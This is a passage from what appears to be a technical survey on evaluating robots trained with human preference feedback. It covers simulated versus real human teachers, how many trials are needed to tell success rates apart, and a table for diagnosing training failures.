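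These teachers answer instantly, never tire, never raise their standards, and have no other work to interrupt. The benchmark also doesn't retest old skills. Above all, each teacher's answers come from the same reward that the benchmark uses to score the robot, whereas a person may want something else. In one type of comparison in *Residual Reward Models* (2025), most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower reward because the higher-scoring movement looked clumsy or indirect.

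Recent papers still rely heavily on such programs. *TREND* (2025) flips 20%, 30% or 40% of a simulated teacher's answers and also tests a vision-language model as the teacher. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) simulates several users with different preferences and alters 16% or 28% of their labels. These tests are good for comparing algorithms under controlled noise, but they can't measure human effort.

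Studies with people tend to be small. *Residual Reward Models* used five volunteers and showed them each clip's true reward to help with close pairs, so their answers are weak evidence of how people judge unaided. Recent work on real robots more often measures human interventions. *OHP-RL* (2026), for example, treats interventions as a sign of what the person prefers and reports less intervention effort on three tasks with a real arm.

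### How many attempts are enough?

Suppose a robot succeeds in 72% of attempts with active querying and 60% with random querying. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it typically varies by chance, is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates and n is the number of attempts per method. With 20 attempts each, the standard error is 14.9 percentage points, so the 12-point difference is only about 0.8 standard errors. Chance could easily produce it. With 500 attempts each, the standard error is 3.0 points and the difference is about 4 standard errors, which is very unlikely to be chance.

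According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent attempts per policy. That many attempts give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. By the same formula, telling 60% from 72% takes about 244. Even 20 successes in 20 attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 83%. *RoboLab* (2026) reports that 10 attempts leave a margin of error of about 30 percentage points either way when the success rate is near 50%.

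Researchers need fewer attempts if they start both policies from the same positions and compare the results in pairs. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) estimates that 57 pairs are enough to detect a 20-point difference, although the number depends on how often the two policies' results differ. Giving partial credit can also reduce the number of attempts. The same survey cites a difference that took 80 pass-or-fail trials to establish but only 18 with a continuous score.

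Evaluators can also stop early by using a sequential test, such as the one in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025), which controls the risk of a false alarm. Repeating an ordinary significance test after every attempt would increase that risk, because each test is another chance of a false alarm. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends the sequential approach to scores other than success or failure.

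Testing one trained policy more times can't show whether the training method works reliably. Suppose success varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 8 points. With three runs per method, the standard error of the difference is at least 6.5 points, so a 12-point advantage is at most 1.8 standard errors, however often the researchers test each policy. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) makes a similar point about factory robots that do one job after another without a reset. Each job depends on the state the previous one left, so the analysis should treat each whole run as one independent observation.

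### Finding the cause of a failure

The same symptom can have several causes, and the wrong remedy can make things worse. These tests help to tell the causes apart.

| Symptom | Likely causes | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Success rises and then falls | Forgetting, false answers or a change in the person's standards | Retrain from the best saved policy with more old data. If success still falls, repeat old questions and check new answers against known outcomes. |
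| Queries never decline | A threshold that always selects a fixed share of states, conflicting answers or a robot that isn't improving | Measure unaided success. If it is rising, fix the threshold at its current value and see whether queries fall. If they don't, repeat some questions to look for conflicts. |
| The filter rejects most answers from one region | A wrong model or an unreliable person | Ask a second person about the rejected moves, and let the robot try them where it is safe. |
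| The robot stops asking but still fails | False confidence or a task beyond the policy's ability | Collect answers at random moments before failures. If training on them helps, the robot stopped asking too soon. |
| Active querying does no better than random | A poor selection score, unanswerable questions or an unsuitable budget | Compare both methods at several budgets, and count ties and "can't tell" answers. |
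| Labels fall but human time doesn't | Harder questions, more interruptions or longer interventions | Compare the time logs for answering, switching and correcting. |
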